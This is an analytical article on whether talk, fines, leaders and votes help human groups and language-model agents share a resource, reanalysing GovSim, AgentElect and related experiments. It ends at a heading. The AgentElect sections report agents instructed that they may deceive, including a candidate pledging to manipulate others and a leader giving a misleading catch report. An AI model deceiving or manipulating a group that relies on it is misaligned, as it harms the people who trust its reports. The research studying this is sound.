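Here $\pi_i$ is the person's own earnings and $n$ is the number of people. The weight $\alpha$ is how much it bothers them to earn less than others, and $\beta$ is how much it bothers them to earn more. Both are zero for a selfish person. Falk and colleagues assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so $\beta$ is no larger than $\alpha$. In a two-player game, someone who is ahead and has a $\beta$ of 0.5 doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player.

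With enough fair-minded people, the commons dilemma turns into a coordination game like the stag hunt. If the others hold back, a fair-minded person wants to hold back too, to avoid getting ahead at their expense. If the others overuse the resource, that person would rather join in than fall behind. Shared restraint and shared overuse are therefore both equilibria, and Falk and colleagues argue that talk helps the group settle on restraint.

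People can agree on a better equilibrium only if one exists. In this model, if all eight people are to invest the same amount, a single selfish member rules out anything better than the selfish result of 64 tokens, because that member would exploit the others' restraint and they would not tolerate it. Falk and colleagues suppose that only a quarter of people are selfish, which they consider rather optimistic. The chance that a group of eight contains no selfish members is then $0.75^8$, or about 10%. The model also allows equilibria in which a few selfish people take more than the rest, but these require most of the group to strongly dislike being ahead of others, which Falk and colleagues doubt is common.

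This explains why silent groups do badly even though many of their members are fair-minded. In the final round of six silent games, when future rewards could no longer encourage restraint, groups invested between 60 and 78 tokens. The same explanation accounts less well for why talk helps, because by the same estimate nine in ten groups would have no better equal arrangement to coordinate on.

Fairness alone is also not enough to reach the best result. If all eight people had a $\beta$ of 0.6, the value Falk and colleagues use in an illustration, the lowest total they could sustain would be about 55 tokens. That would give them a little over 70% of the maximum net yield, compared with 99% for the 10-token groups that talked.

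Talk must therefore change something besides people's expectations. Falk and colleagues suggest that it also allows fair-minded members to discipline selfish ones, which fits the scoldings. A dislike of breaking promises would also explain what expectations do not. Falk and colleagues note that Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland discussed nine possible explanations in 1994. On the evidence here, people who talk seem to learn how many of the others will cooperate and then hold themselves and each other to a plan, but no experiment has cleanly measured the effect of each in a group that shares a resource.

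### Do fines add anything?

In the Indiana experiments with fines, subjects could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from another player. The screen now showed what each player had invested, with players identified only by a computer number. A purely selfish person would never pay the fee, since the whole group shares the benefit.

Subjects often paid the fee to fine others. They mostly fined the people who had invested the most, and they fined more when the fee was low. But some who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on low investors, whom they suspected of having fined them. Without talk, fining raised the net yield from 21% to 37%, but subtracting the fees and fines left only 9%, so these groups would have been better off without the power to fine.

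Fines worked better after a conversation. One discussion followed by fines produced 67% after all costs, compared with 55% for one discussion alone. This 12-point gain was smaller than the 34 points that the discussion added by itself.

The most impressive result came from groups that met to decide whether to have fines, how large to make them, and how much everyone should invest. Those that adopted fines got 93% of the maximum and lost only 3 percentage points of that to fees and fines. These groups seem to have rarely needed to fine anyone once they had agreed on a plan and a punishment.

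This doesn't prove that choosing their own fines made people cooperate. Only four of the six groups adopted such a system, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with. The other two averaged 56%, and their members broke agreements in 42% of decisions. Counting all six groups equally, the average is about 81%, slightly better than the 73% from repeated talk. These subjects had also played the earlier versions of the game, so experience could explain part of the difference.

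A later experiment gave clearer evidence against fines. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, subjects managed a resource with nonlinear returns, as in the Indiana game. The power to punish others did not increase cooperation or yield, whether or not subjects could also talk and make informal agreements. Talk and agreements worked significantly better than punishment.

Both sets of results show that fines without talk are a poor way to protect a shared resource. They differ on whether fines help a group that can already talk, and even in the Indiana experiments the net benefit of fines was modest unless the group had chosen them itself.

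Talk also helped in another experiment, where the resource was spread out in space. Researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, including Ostrom, had people move figures around a screen to collect tokens. A press account of their paper in *Science* was headlined *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

Punishment may do harm if people think it is unfair. Falk and colleagues warn that a formal penalty can drive out voluntary cooperation. They think this depends a good deal on the kind of penalty, and that users can punish each other for cheating without spoiling a cooperative atmosphere.

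### Unequal users and real resources

Everyone in the Indiana experiments had the same number of tokens and the same opportunities, which made agreement easier because an equal split was the obvious fair answer. Real users of a resource often differ. For example, a farmer at the head of an irrigation canal can take water before the farmers downstream, and may see little reason to accept an equal share.

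Talk might help less when users are unequal, since a group that can't agree on what is fair may never make promises. The evidence is thin. Ostrom's 1999 article lists an experiment on unequal users by Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994) among those that fit the general findings, but in 2002 Ostrom still named differences between users as one of two major puzzles for the theory, along with group size.

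Outside the laboratory, many communities govern their own resources successfully. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* describes a study by Lam of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers had built some of them from mud, rock, timber and sticks, and these produced higher crop yields than systems with modern concrete and iron headworks run by national agencies. In several countries, governments that nationalized forests took away the legal standing of villagers' own rules but lacked the staff to enforce new ones. People then used the forests as though nobody owned them. Ostrom uses such field research, alongside the laboratory results, to dispute the idea that governments always manage resources better than users do.

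These cases can't show how much of the success is due to talk. Farmers who share a canal talk, but they also watch each other, know who took too much, and can punish them. Monitoring takes time, and somebody has to be willing to do it. In a model of irrigation that Ostrom developed with Weissing, farmers keep water theft in check only if those who catch a thief gain enough from it to make keeping watch worthwhile. If theft goes unchecked, people who would gladly limit themselves if everyone else did may decide that their restraint only benefits cheats.

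## What happens when language-model agents cannot talk?

Language-model agents that cannot talk usually take more than their share of a common resource, but it is less clear whether they destroy it sooner. The best-known evidence is an ablation in GovSim, in which Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion and compared these silent groups with groups that could talk.

The test without communication covered only the four models that had sustained the resource for twelve months in more than 10% of ordinary runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B. The paper reports that agents without communication overuse the resource by 22%, although its introduction says 21%. That figure is a difference in percentage points. Averaged across models and scenarios, over-usage was 23.6% with communication and 45.0% without it, a gap of 21.4 points. Over-usage therefore nearly doubled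 when agents could not talk.

### How much more did silent groups overuse?

This table gives over-usage with talk, then without it:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4% → 31.7% | 24.6% → 57.7% | 7.6% → 54.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.5% → 11.3% | 35.1% → 73.7% | 11.4% → 38.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 18.8% → 38.9% | 9.9% → 79.2% | 34.5% → 51.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 28.5% → 25.7% | 56.6% → 25.3% | 55.8% → 53.7% |

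Three of the models appear to do worse in every scenario when they cannot talk. Qwen-110B does slightly better without talking in the fishery and river scenarios, and much better in the pasture scenario.

Piatti and colleagues seem to have scored the talking and silent groups differently. Over-usage should be a share of all harvests, but for the talking groups the divisor also seems to include something else, probably group chat messages.

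This would explain two puzzling scores from groups that emptied the lake in the first month. Claude 3 Haiku's 35.71% is exactly 5 divided by 14, as if the software had counted nine messages along with the five harvests. Llama-2-70B's 59.72% is the average five runs would give if three runs had three messages each and two had four. The published spread between runs also fits this explanation.

Silent groups send no messages, so their scores are correct. GPT-4o's 31.67% in the silent fishery is 95 of the 300 harvests in five full-length runs. With talk, GPT-4-turbo's 0.51% would be about 1.5 harvests out of 300, which is not a whole number.

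If this explanation is correct, the published figures understate over-usage in the groups that could talk. With nine messages a month, their actual over-usage would be 2.8 times the published figure. For GPT-4-turbo in the pasture, this correction would raise over-usage with talk from 35% to 98%, compared with 74% without talk. The average gap of 22 points between groups with and without talk is therefore unreliable and might disappear.

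But some of the individual gaps are too large for this error to explain. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo agents still overuse the resource more when they cannot talk in the fishery and on the river, and so do Claude 3 Opus agents in the pasture. The clearest case is GPT-4o in the fishery, where agents overfished in about 1% of harvests with talk and 32% without, even after the correction.

### Did silent groups collapse sooner?

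Survival time does not depend on how the software counts excessive harvests. This table gives the average number of months the resource lasted, again with talk and then without:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 4.0 | 9.2 → 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 2.8 | 5.8 → 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 10.2 | 3.2 → 4.4 | 3.6 → 3.0 |

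Talking groups lasted longer in five of the twelve comparisons, silent groups in five, and both lasted the full year in the other two. On average, silent groups lasted about one month less. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. Each agent in the silent groups also caught about 4 tons less in total, a difference that is even harder to distinguish from chance.

The agents' total catches became less equal without talk, a change unlikely to be due to chance. This may explain how GPT-4o's silent groups could overfish so often without the fish stock collapsing during the year. Suppose one agent takes 14 tons from a full lake and the other four take 9 each. The group has taken 50 tons, so the lake refills, but one of the five harvests counts as overuse. Talk may have helped these agents settle on the same catch even when the lake was in no danger.

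The survival results are also noisy. When Claude 3 Opus agents could talk, they ruined the river in the first month of every run, while the silent groups lasted almost four months on average. The conversations can't have caused this, because the agents make their first choice before anyone has spoken. Either the difference is due to chance or something else changed, such as the wording of the rules. Other gaps of two or three months in the table could have the same explanation.

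### What else disappeared with the conversation?

The discussion opens with the mayor's report of everyone's catch, so removing the discussion may also have removed the report. Piatti and colleagues don't say whether the silent agents still received it.

Without the report, an agent could still use the size of the stock to work out some of what the others took. If the lake falls from 100 tons to 80, the group must have caught 60 tons and left 40. An agent that took 10 tons then knows that the other four took 50 between them, but not how much each one took. If the lake is full again, the agent learns only that the group took 50 tons or less.

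People in the Indiana experiments were in a similar position, since they saw the group's total but not each other's investments. They still gained a lot from talking, so agents may not need individual reports to benefit from it. But a group can't single out an overfisher for punishment without knowing who it is, so the silent groups may also have lost a deterrent.

Removing communication also removed the step that saves an agreed limit in the agents' memory for later months. Without that step, each agent has to work out a limit again every month or find it in its own earlier reflections.

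Leaving out the models that failed anyway was partly sensible. A group that empties the lake in the first month does so before its first discussion, so removing the discussion can't make it collapse sooner. But Piatti and colleagues chose the four models because their ordinary runs had gone well. Each model had only 15 such runs, so some of its success may have been luck that the silent runs would not repeat, which would make silence look more harmful than it is. The cutoff also excluded GPT-4, whose groups lasted 3.9 months on average, long enough for several discussions.

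The replications of GovSim concentrated on other claims, so they neither support nor undermine the results of the communication ablation. Curvo and colleagues retested the effects of model size and of the hint about the sustainable catch. Van Erven and colleagues reproduced the results on model size and added reasoning models. Silverio and colleagues tested three claims from the original paper, none of them about communication.

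Curvo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They placed one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month but cut its catch after the conversation. They credit the conversation, but they did not test the same group without it, so the agent might have cut back anyway after seeing the lake shrink or the others take less.

### A shared settlement on Mars

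GovSim's agents talk only after they harvest, but players in the game Port of Mars talk before they decide, so talk can help from the first round. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had groups of five Gemini 1.5 Flash agents play Port of Mars.

The agents are early residents of a Martian settlement. In each round, they divide their time between maintaining the settlement and pursuing their own goals, which earn points. They can also play "dirty cards" that earn points by damaging the settlement. Wear and random events damage it further, and if it collapses, everyone's points fall to zero. Maintaining a shared settlement is a slightly different problem from limiting a catch, but each agent still gains by leaving the work to others.

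The game lasts nine rounds, though the agents aren't told this. Slumbers and colleagues told each agent how much it cared about the others, so every group ranged from a competitive member to an altruistic one. They then compared games with and without the planning meeting.

The settlement survived in 81% of games with meetings and 71% without. The difference is modest, and with 100 games in each condition, chance alone would produce one this large about one time in ten. The agents' spending on maintenance is better evidence that meetings matter. All five kinds of agent spent less without meetings, and the drop was statistically significant for three of them, including the most competitive.

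Meetings had less effect on the use of dirty cards, and no detectable effect on how often the most competitive agent played them. Slumbers and colleagues note that the agents often discussed maintenance but rarely mentioned these cards. This suggests that what the agents discussed mattered. If meetings had helped only because the extra text made the model's behavior steadier or more cooperative in general, the agents would probably have played fewer dirty cards too.

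Port of Mars may also isolate the effect of talk better than GovSim does. The summary that agents carry from one round to the next covers trades and maintenance spending as well as the meeting, so agents still have a record of what happened when the meeting is removed.

### When talking costs energy

Talk can also use up the resource agents need to survive. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) gave five agents a stock of energy and deducted some for every token (a word or part of a word) they generated. Because sending a message uses energy, this isn't cheap talk in the strict sense.

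The agents earn energy by answering exam questions, and they get more for harder ones. If two agents solve the same question, they split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy drops out unless another agent donates some. Each day, before choosing what to do, every agent recommends an action to each member of the group, but no one has to follow the advice.

Larger models use more energy per token. The largest uses 45 units per thousand tokens, nearly a quarter of the reward for an easy question.

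Hansen and colleagues ran this simulation with and without the discussion, in one version telling the agents to maximize their own energy and in another the group's. Each run lasted up to 30 days, and they ran each condition five times. The averages per run were:

| Measure | Own energy: talk → no talk | Group's energy: talk → no talk |
|---|---|---|
| Days the largest model stayed active | 5.2 → 15.6 | 10.4 → 23.6 |
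| Times agents chose the same question | 12.8 → 21.0 | 8.6 → 21.4 |
| Share of attempts at hard questions | 38.1% → 20.0% | 36.1% → 22.5% |

Removing the discussion saved energy, and the agents that had tended to run out stayed active longer. But they also collided over questions more often, and Hansen and colleagues conclude from this that discussion is vital for coordination.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because more agents can collide when more stay active. In another experiment, where the agents could talk but tokens were cheaper, all five lasted the full 30 days. They collided 19.2 times per run when maximizing their own energy and 20.0 times when maximizing the group's, almost as often as the silent agents.

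Adjusting for the number of active agents removes most of the difference. Among agents maximizing their own energy, two agents that attempted questions on the same day collided roughly 9% of the time, whether or not they could talk. Among agents maximizing the group's energy, the rate was roughly 7% with talk and 9% without. These estimates from averages suggest that talk did little to prevent collisions.

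Talk had a clearer effect on which questions agents chose. Without it, they attempted far fewer hard ones. A change in which agents stayed active can't easily explain this, because hard questions still made up about 40% of attempts when all five were active and could talk. But attempting more hard questions didn't make up for the energy used in discussion. Each of the five agents was tested under two goals, and in nine of these ten cases the agent earned more per unit of energy without discussion.

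### Can better reasoning replace talk?

Silent agents can manage a shared resource well if a prompt gets them to think about the group. *Theory of Scene* found this in a silent version of GovSim, in which agents see one another's past harvests. It used Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model, and ran 50 games for each reasoning approach in each of the three scenarios.

In one condition, the prompt asked agents to reason about the situation and then take the most useful action. These groups lasted an average of 3.2 rounds out of 12. (The published survival figure is 26.5%, which seems to be a share of the twelve rounds, because groups that emptied the resource immediately scored one twelfth.)

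Some of these agents correctly calculated that the pasture could lose half its grass and still grow back completely, but then each agent took half. That would be sustainable if only one shepherd used the pasture.

A different prompt raised average survival to 10.2 rounds. It asked each agent to consider whether everyone already had a separate part, and whether the task required them to act together, divide something up or take turns. The agents then divided the sustainable harvest by the number of agents. From a full lake, that gives 10 tons each, the same quota a group that could talk would need. When the experimenters removed the question about separate parts, survival fell to about 7 rounds, because agents divided the whole resource and took 20 units each.

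This prompt told agents to divide a resource into separate shares if whatever one agent takes is lost to the others. So the experiment shows that general advice can replace a conversation, at least for identical agents, but not that the model would have found the same solution without it. No groups in the experiment could talk, so we also can't tell whether talk would have worked as well as the better prompt.

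Seeing each other's past harvests made little difference to the agents with the better prompt. When the experimenters hid this information, the groups still lasted 9.8 rounds, so these agents didn't need to know who had overharvested to hold back themselves. This makes it a little less likely that GovSim's silent groups did badly mainly because they lost the mayor's report, though agents without the better prompt might rely on the report more.

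Piatti and colleagues also tested models one at a time, and the results suggest that arithmetic was often not the main obstacle to sustainable fishing. They asked each model for the largest equal catch that would keep the lake from shrinking. Llama-3-70B answered correctly every time, but when they asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time. GPT-4o got the limit right 97% of the time and chose a sustainable catch 53% of the time.

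These models could work out the limit but often didn't use it. Talking about limits might help just by raising the question, and a hint or a better prompt can do the same. This is probably the main reason talk helps in GovSim, and it fits the finding that many failing groups succeeded when given a single sentence stating the sustainable catch.

GPT-4o groups that could not talk still overfished in almost a third of harvests, even though the model could nearly always calculate the limit. When agents could talk, the conversation may have reminded them to do the calculation or reassured them that the others would hold back too, but the ablation can't separate these explanations. People who were told the best joint strategy but couldn't discuss it soon went back to overusing the resource, so reassurance may matter for models as well.

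These comparisons are a poor guide to the strongest current models. GovSim's ablation and the Port of Mars experiment used models from 2024, and the largest model in the Energy Society has only 9 billion parameters. If newer models account for the group's limit without being prompted, removing talk should lower their performance less in a game as simple as GovSim.

Talk might still protect a group from occasional mistakes. In *Theory of Scene*, even the groups with the better prompt often failed in games of up to 120 rounds. Half had ruined the pasture by round 12, and half had ruined the river by round 28. They usually harvested sustainably until one round when they divided up the whole resource instead of half of it. A quota that every agent had agreed to and stored in memory might have prevented this, although the experiment didn't test that.

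Talk could also help when an equal split is impossible. With 100 agents and a full lake, the sustainable share is half a ton each, but GovSim accepts only whole tons. The lake can stay full only if 50 agents take one ton and 50 take none. Agents that reason alike may all conclude this and still not know who should go without. They could decide by the numbers in their names, but only if they all thought of the same rule. In a conversation, one agent could propose a rule and the rest could adopt it, provided the 50 who got nothing accepted it.

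## What do the agents say, and how do they set a quota for each?

Piatti and colleagues found that in most GovSim conversations, the agents agree on a catch limit at or below the sustainability threshold. They usually express it as an equal quota for each agent. Some groups calculate how many fish they can catch sustainably, while others haggle until whoever objected most accepts the number.

### Sorting the remarks

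Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo read every remark from the four models they had also tested without talk, and assign it to one of eight types. They then combined the types into three groups:

| Group | Types of remark |
|---|---|
| Information | Sharing facts, identifying a problem, proposing a solution |
| Negotiation | Persuading, seeking consensus, disagreeing |
| Relational | Excusing one's own behavior, punishing |

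One of the paper's authors labelled 100 random remarks by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo on 72% of them.

The paper gives two different figures for negotiation. Its results section says that 54% of remarks were negotiation, 45% information and 1% relational, but its introduction says 62% were negotiation. The detailed figures in the appendix support the introduction. Their plain average is 62% negotiation, 36% information and 1% relational. Here is the share of negotiation for each model:

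| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68% | 74% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen-110B | 66% | 20% | 30% |

Not much depends on which figure is right, because the information and negotiation categories overlap. Proposing a solution counts as information and seeking consensus counts as negotiation, so an agent that suggests a quota and asks whether everyone agrees is doing both. GPT-4-turbo could give each remark only one label.

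Agents that negotiated more didn't reliably do better. GPT-4-turbo agents negotiated in 74% of their remarks about the pasture and ruined it in two months. Claude 3 Opus agents negotiated a little less and sustained it for ten months on average.

Agents may have criticized each other more often than the 1% for relational remarks suggests, because GPT-4-turbo could have labelled a complaint about overfishing as identifying a problem or as persuasion. The definition of punishment also requires imposing consequences, and agents in GovSim can't fine or exclude anyone. Piatti and colleagues noticed that an agent that had caught a lot of fish usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

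### Caution and haggling

In one fishery conversation among GPT-4 agents, the mayor reports that Jack caught 9 tons and the other four caught 10 each. John points out that this leaves 51 tons, enough for the lake to refill, but worries about what would happen if anyone caught more. He suggests a limit for the whole group, and Kate proposes 40 tons a month.

An equal split gives each agent 8 tons a month, 2 fewer than the lake can sustain per agent. Each agent would forgo 24 tons over a year, but one agent could take up to 18 tons in a month without shrinking the lake if the others kept to 8. Piatti and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo in particular as tending to be too cautious.

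Haggling can raise the quota instead. Faulkner and colleagues built AgentElect, an extension of GovSim with elected leaders and, in most runs, eight agents. They also made the growth of the fish stock unpredictable by multiplying what remains each month by a random factor between 1 and 3.

In one conversation among GPT-4o agents, the leader is Julia, whose instructions make her altruistic. She has proposed a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, who caught 20 tons the month before, objects that this would hurt his income and suggests 6. Emma, Luke, Noah and Olivia support a higher quota, the last three in almost the same words. Julia offers 5 tons. Jack and Emma hold out for 6, so she offers 5.5. Luke accepts, and the conversation ends.

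Each of Julia's new offers is about halfway between her previous number and Jack's. Nobody calculates how large a catch the lake can sustain. Kate and Liam never speak, and only Luke explicitly accepts the final figure.

The transcript doesn't give the size of the stock, so it isn't clear how much harm the compromise did. If the lake was full, raising the quota from 4.1 to 5.5 tons lowered its chance of refilling completely from about 76% to 61%. But if Julia got 4.1 by dividing half the stock among eight agents, the lake held only about 66 tons. Taking 5.5 tons each would then leave about 22 tons, which would grow to 43 in an average month, and the same quota would empty the lake the month after.

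In another conversation, among GPT-4.1 agents, the leader, Kate, proposes a total of 40 tons, or 5 per agent. Jack, who caught 50 tons the month before, suggests that agents who catch less could trade or sell their unused quotas. Kate agrees that an agent could obtain up to 2 extra tons this way, as long as the group's total stays within 40. This is a better compromise than splitting the difference because Jack can fish more without raising the total.

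However, the simulation has no way to buy or sell quotas, so any trade would be just another promise. In a third conversation, the agents discuss a quota of 1 ton each, and four of them volunteer for a committee to plan a fund for fishermen who would struggle on so little. The simulation has no funds or committees either, so some of the talk is about institutions the agents cannot create.

The agents' unanimity is also less impressive than it looks. Julia, Emma and Luke all endorse Kate's trading plan in nearly identical language, and Luke ends by asking himself, by name, for his thoughts. Because identical models are reading the same conversation, an agent may repeat the previous remark without weighing the proposal again. This can help a group agree quickly, but it could just as easily spread a bad number.

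### What the agents remember

Agreed quotas seem to enter the agents' memories through a fixed sentence. The memories printed in Piatti and colleagues and in AgentElect both contain "The community agreed on a maximum limit of", followed by 10 tons per person in one and 5 in the other.

An arrangement like Kate's trading plan would not fit into that sentence, but the agents' freer notes on each conversation can include details. In one AgentElect run, the notes record a 5-ton quota, a willingness to adjust it if anyone faces hardship, and a working group to monitor how fast the fish are growing back.

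### Failing while everyone keeps the agreement

Agents can empty the lake even if they all keep their promises. Suppose GovSim's five agents take 10 tons each in the first month, then agree to take 15 tons each per month and keep to that limit. In month 2 they take 75 of the 100 tons, and the remaining 25 double to 50. In month 3 they try to take 75 tons again, but the lake has only 50, so each agent gets about 10 tons and the fishery collapses.

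A collapse is therefore not evidence that the agents broke their agreement. The group could still have prevented it by meeting after month 2 and cutting the quota to 5 tons each, which would have held the stock at 50.

More generally, if five agents each take a fixed quota of $q$ tons, the lake holds steady only when it starts the month with $10q$ tons. Until the lake is full or empty, any gap between the stock $h$ and this level doubles every month:

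$$h_{t+1} - 10q = 2\,(h_t - 10q)$$

With a quota of 15 tons, the stock would have to be 150 tons to stay steady, but the lake can hold only 100. Even if the lake starts full, the stock falls to 50 tons the next month and to zero the month after.

A fixed quota of 10 tons is sustainable only if nobody ever exceeds it. If Kate takes one extra ton from a full lake and everyone then returns to 10 tons each, the stock falls to 98 tons, then 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36. The lake then holds less than the 50 tons the group would take next.

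With a quota of 8 tons, the steady level is only 80 tons, so Kate could take 27 tons once and the lake would still recover. This is the best argument for the 40-ton limit in the GPT-4 conversation. The group could avoid the problem more easily by recalculating the quota each month so that each agent takes a tenth of whatever is in the lake.

GovSim's monthly meetings make it easy to revise the quota, and many leaders in AgentElect promise in their agendas to do so. But agents can keep using a familiar number. In the run with the working group, they kept renewing the quota of 5 tons each, and by the sixth month the lake had 76 tons. At that quota, the eight agents would take 40 tons, slightly more than the 38 that the lake could replace in an average month.

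### Electing someone to propose the quota

AgentElect adds an election before each harvest. Four agents are candidates, and each writes an agenda describing its principles and how it would allocate and enforce quotas. The remaining agents read the agendas in random order and vote. The candidate with the most votes becomes the leader, and all the agents have the winning agenda in their prompts when they decide how much to fish. After the harvest, the leader reports the catches and opens the discussion. A run lasts up to six months.

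Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates different personalities. An altruistic candidate puts the group ahead of itself, a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, an individualistic one cares only about its own income, and a competitive one also wants the others to do worse. They gave the voters no particular personality. In half the runs, the researchers instructed agents to be honest and explain their reasoning, and in the other half they allowed agents to conceal and manipulate information.

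According to the paper's main results, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total and lasted 128.6% longer than leaderless groups. Its tables imply smaller gains. Averaged over all eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instructions, total catches rose by about 43% and survival time by about 58%.

This table gives the average number of months survived, out of six. The last column is for groups that had the same prosocial leader throughout, with no election.

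| Model and group size | Instructions | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | Honest | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | Deceptive | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | Honest | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | Deceptive | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | Honest | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | Deceptive | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
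| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | Honest | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | Deceptive | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Much of the benefit may come from receiving a plan before the first harvest. Groups with elected leaders read an agenda before they harvest. Leaderless groups have no candidates to write one, so they first harvest before anyone has proposed a limit, as in GovSim. All the leaderless groups of 20 ruined the lake in that first month, before any discussion. A discussion before the first harvest might have helped the leaderless groups just as much.

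Timing doesn't explain everything, though. Leaderless Gemini 2.5 Flash groups with honest instructions almost always lasted six months, but they caught only 114 tons in total. With elected leaders, they caught 213 tons and lasted about as long. The leaders seem to have helped these groups catch more fish from a lake they were already preserving.

A permanent prosocial leader beat the elected leaders on survival in all eight rows. This suggests that a sensible leader is more useful than an election, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to elections. The groups that held elections usually included selfish candidates, who went on fishing whether they won or lost, while the groups with a permanent prosocial leader had none. In one set of GPT-4o groups, the competitive candidate took more than 11 tons a month, when the average sustainable share was 6.25.

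Elections protect a group from having to keep a bad leader. GPT-4o groups with a permanent competitive leader and honest instructions lasted an average of 1.1 months, and the leader took about 35 tons a month. When voters had a choice, competitive candidates often got no votes, while prosocial and altruistic ones did best.

But the voters had an easy choice. Although the candidates were instructed to keep their personality type private, one individualistic candidate wrote in its agenda that its primary goal was to maximize its own income and that it would manipulate the others into accepting lower quotas. Rejecting this candidate shows only that voters understood the agenda. Faulkner and colleagues' results don't show whether voters could spot a selfish candidate who wrote a public-spirited one.

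The leaders' personalities also affected how they argued. Faulkner and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the remarks of permanent leaders running on GPT-4o. With honest instructions, it classified 71% of prosocial leaders' remarks as cooperative, compared with 36% for competitive leaders. Competitive leaders relied more on logical arguments and half as much on emotional appeals. Three other models gave similar labels, although agreement with people would be stronger evidence.

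Electing a leader creates a new risk, because the leader also controls the report that opens the discussion. One competitive leader, who was allowed to deceive, reported a total catch of 144 tons from a lake that had held 100, and told the group that 56 tons were left. The figure of 56 comes from doubling the stock before subtracting the catch. Faulkner and colleagues treat this as an attempt to mislead the group, but a mistake in the order of the calculation would give the same figure. If the group used that report to negotiate its next quota, it would be allocating fish that did not exist.

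### Voting on the words of a rule

Agents can also vote directly on a rule, with no leader and no conversation, as they do in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and colleagues used a vote partly because conversations among many agents require too many calls to the language model. Their method needs two calls per agent per round, one to propose a rule and one to vote.

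Agents in this simulation also share a lake, but nobody tells them how their catch depends on their effort or how quickly the fish population recovers. They have to learn this from what happens to them and to others. Each agent must eat a fixed amount of fish every round or eventually starve. A run ends when the lake is nearly empty, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

In each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish, on a scale from 0 to 1, and may punish another agent by reducing its earnings. Every agent then proposes a written community policy, and they all vote. The software includes the exact text of the winning policy in every agent's prompts for the next round's fishing and punishment decisions.

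The policies start badly and improve. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 agents first propose that everyone fish at full effort, reasoning that this will keep the lake full. By round 10 they propose an effort of 0.6. GPT-4o agents lower their proposals more slowly, from 1.0 to 0.9, then 0.8, and reach 0.6 by round 30. These agents have to find a sustainable quota by trial and error, whereas GovSim's agents could calculate one before the first harvest.

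Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of the vote by removing it. They also tested removing information about how other agents were doing, which lets agents imitate the most successful. Groups with neither the vote nor this information lasted an average of 16.2 rounds. Groups that could only imitate lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that could only vote lasted 27.1.

Results with voting alone differed widely between models. Groups of GPT-4o agents that could only vote lasted 16.7 rounds, about the same as the overall average for groups with neither mechanism, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B groups averaged 32.3. The benefit of voting depends on the quality of the proposals and the voters' ability to choose between them, so a model that lowers its fishing effort too slowly may gain little from it.

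Voting alone worked best in groups whose agents started with selfish instructions, such as to take as much as possible before others do. These groups lasted 38.2 rounds. This may be because too much restraint can also end a run. Gupta and colleagues report that smaller models starting with altruistic instructions sometimes fished too little and starved.

The agents could punish each other in every version, so a shared rule may have worked partly by making clear who deserved punishment. Without a shared rule, each agent had only its own idea of what counted as overfishing.

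### What does a vote add to discussion?

Neither study directly compares voting with open discussion. Gupta and colleagues replaced discussion with a vote, while Faulkner and colleagues let every group hold discussions but gave only some groups leaders and elections. Their results still suggest that a vote can do a few things a conversation may not.

A GovSim conversation ends when an agent declares it over, whether or not everyone has agreed. In the discussion that ended at 5.5 tons, most of the agents who had asked for more never responded to the final offer, and two said nothing at all. A vote on a written quota would have made the group's decision clear, because every agent would have faced the same options and read the same result.

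It also lets the group compare several plans. An open discussion can center on the first number anyone suggests, as it did with Jack's 6 tons. In AgentElect, voters see all four agendas before choosing, and the random order limits the advantage of being listed first.

However, discussion can undo the result of a vote. Julia had already won an election when the others persuaded her to raise the quota from 4.1 tons. Faulkner and colleagues found that losing candidates generally remained influential. They counted how often agents mentioned each other or nominated each other to speak next, and found no statistically significant difference between competitive and prosocial candidates, even though voters had overwhelmingly preferred the prosocial ones. A losing candidate's influence could be useful when that candidate has noticed a mistake in the winning plan, but it is less useful when the candidate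 only wants a larger catch.

Votes aren't binding in either simulation, so agents can approve a quota and then exceed it. Voting may matter less than having one written rule that everyone sees. An experimenter could test this by picking one agent's proposal at random each month and sending it to the whole group before the harvest. If these groups lasted as long as groups that voted, voting would add little beyond giving everyone the same rule before the harvest.

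## How does a conversation change the next harvest?

When a GovSim agent decides how much to fish, it sees a list of memories instead of last month's conversation. The conversation affects the catch through whatever was added to that list.

### From the group chat to the catch

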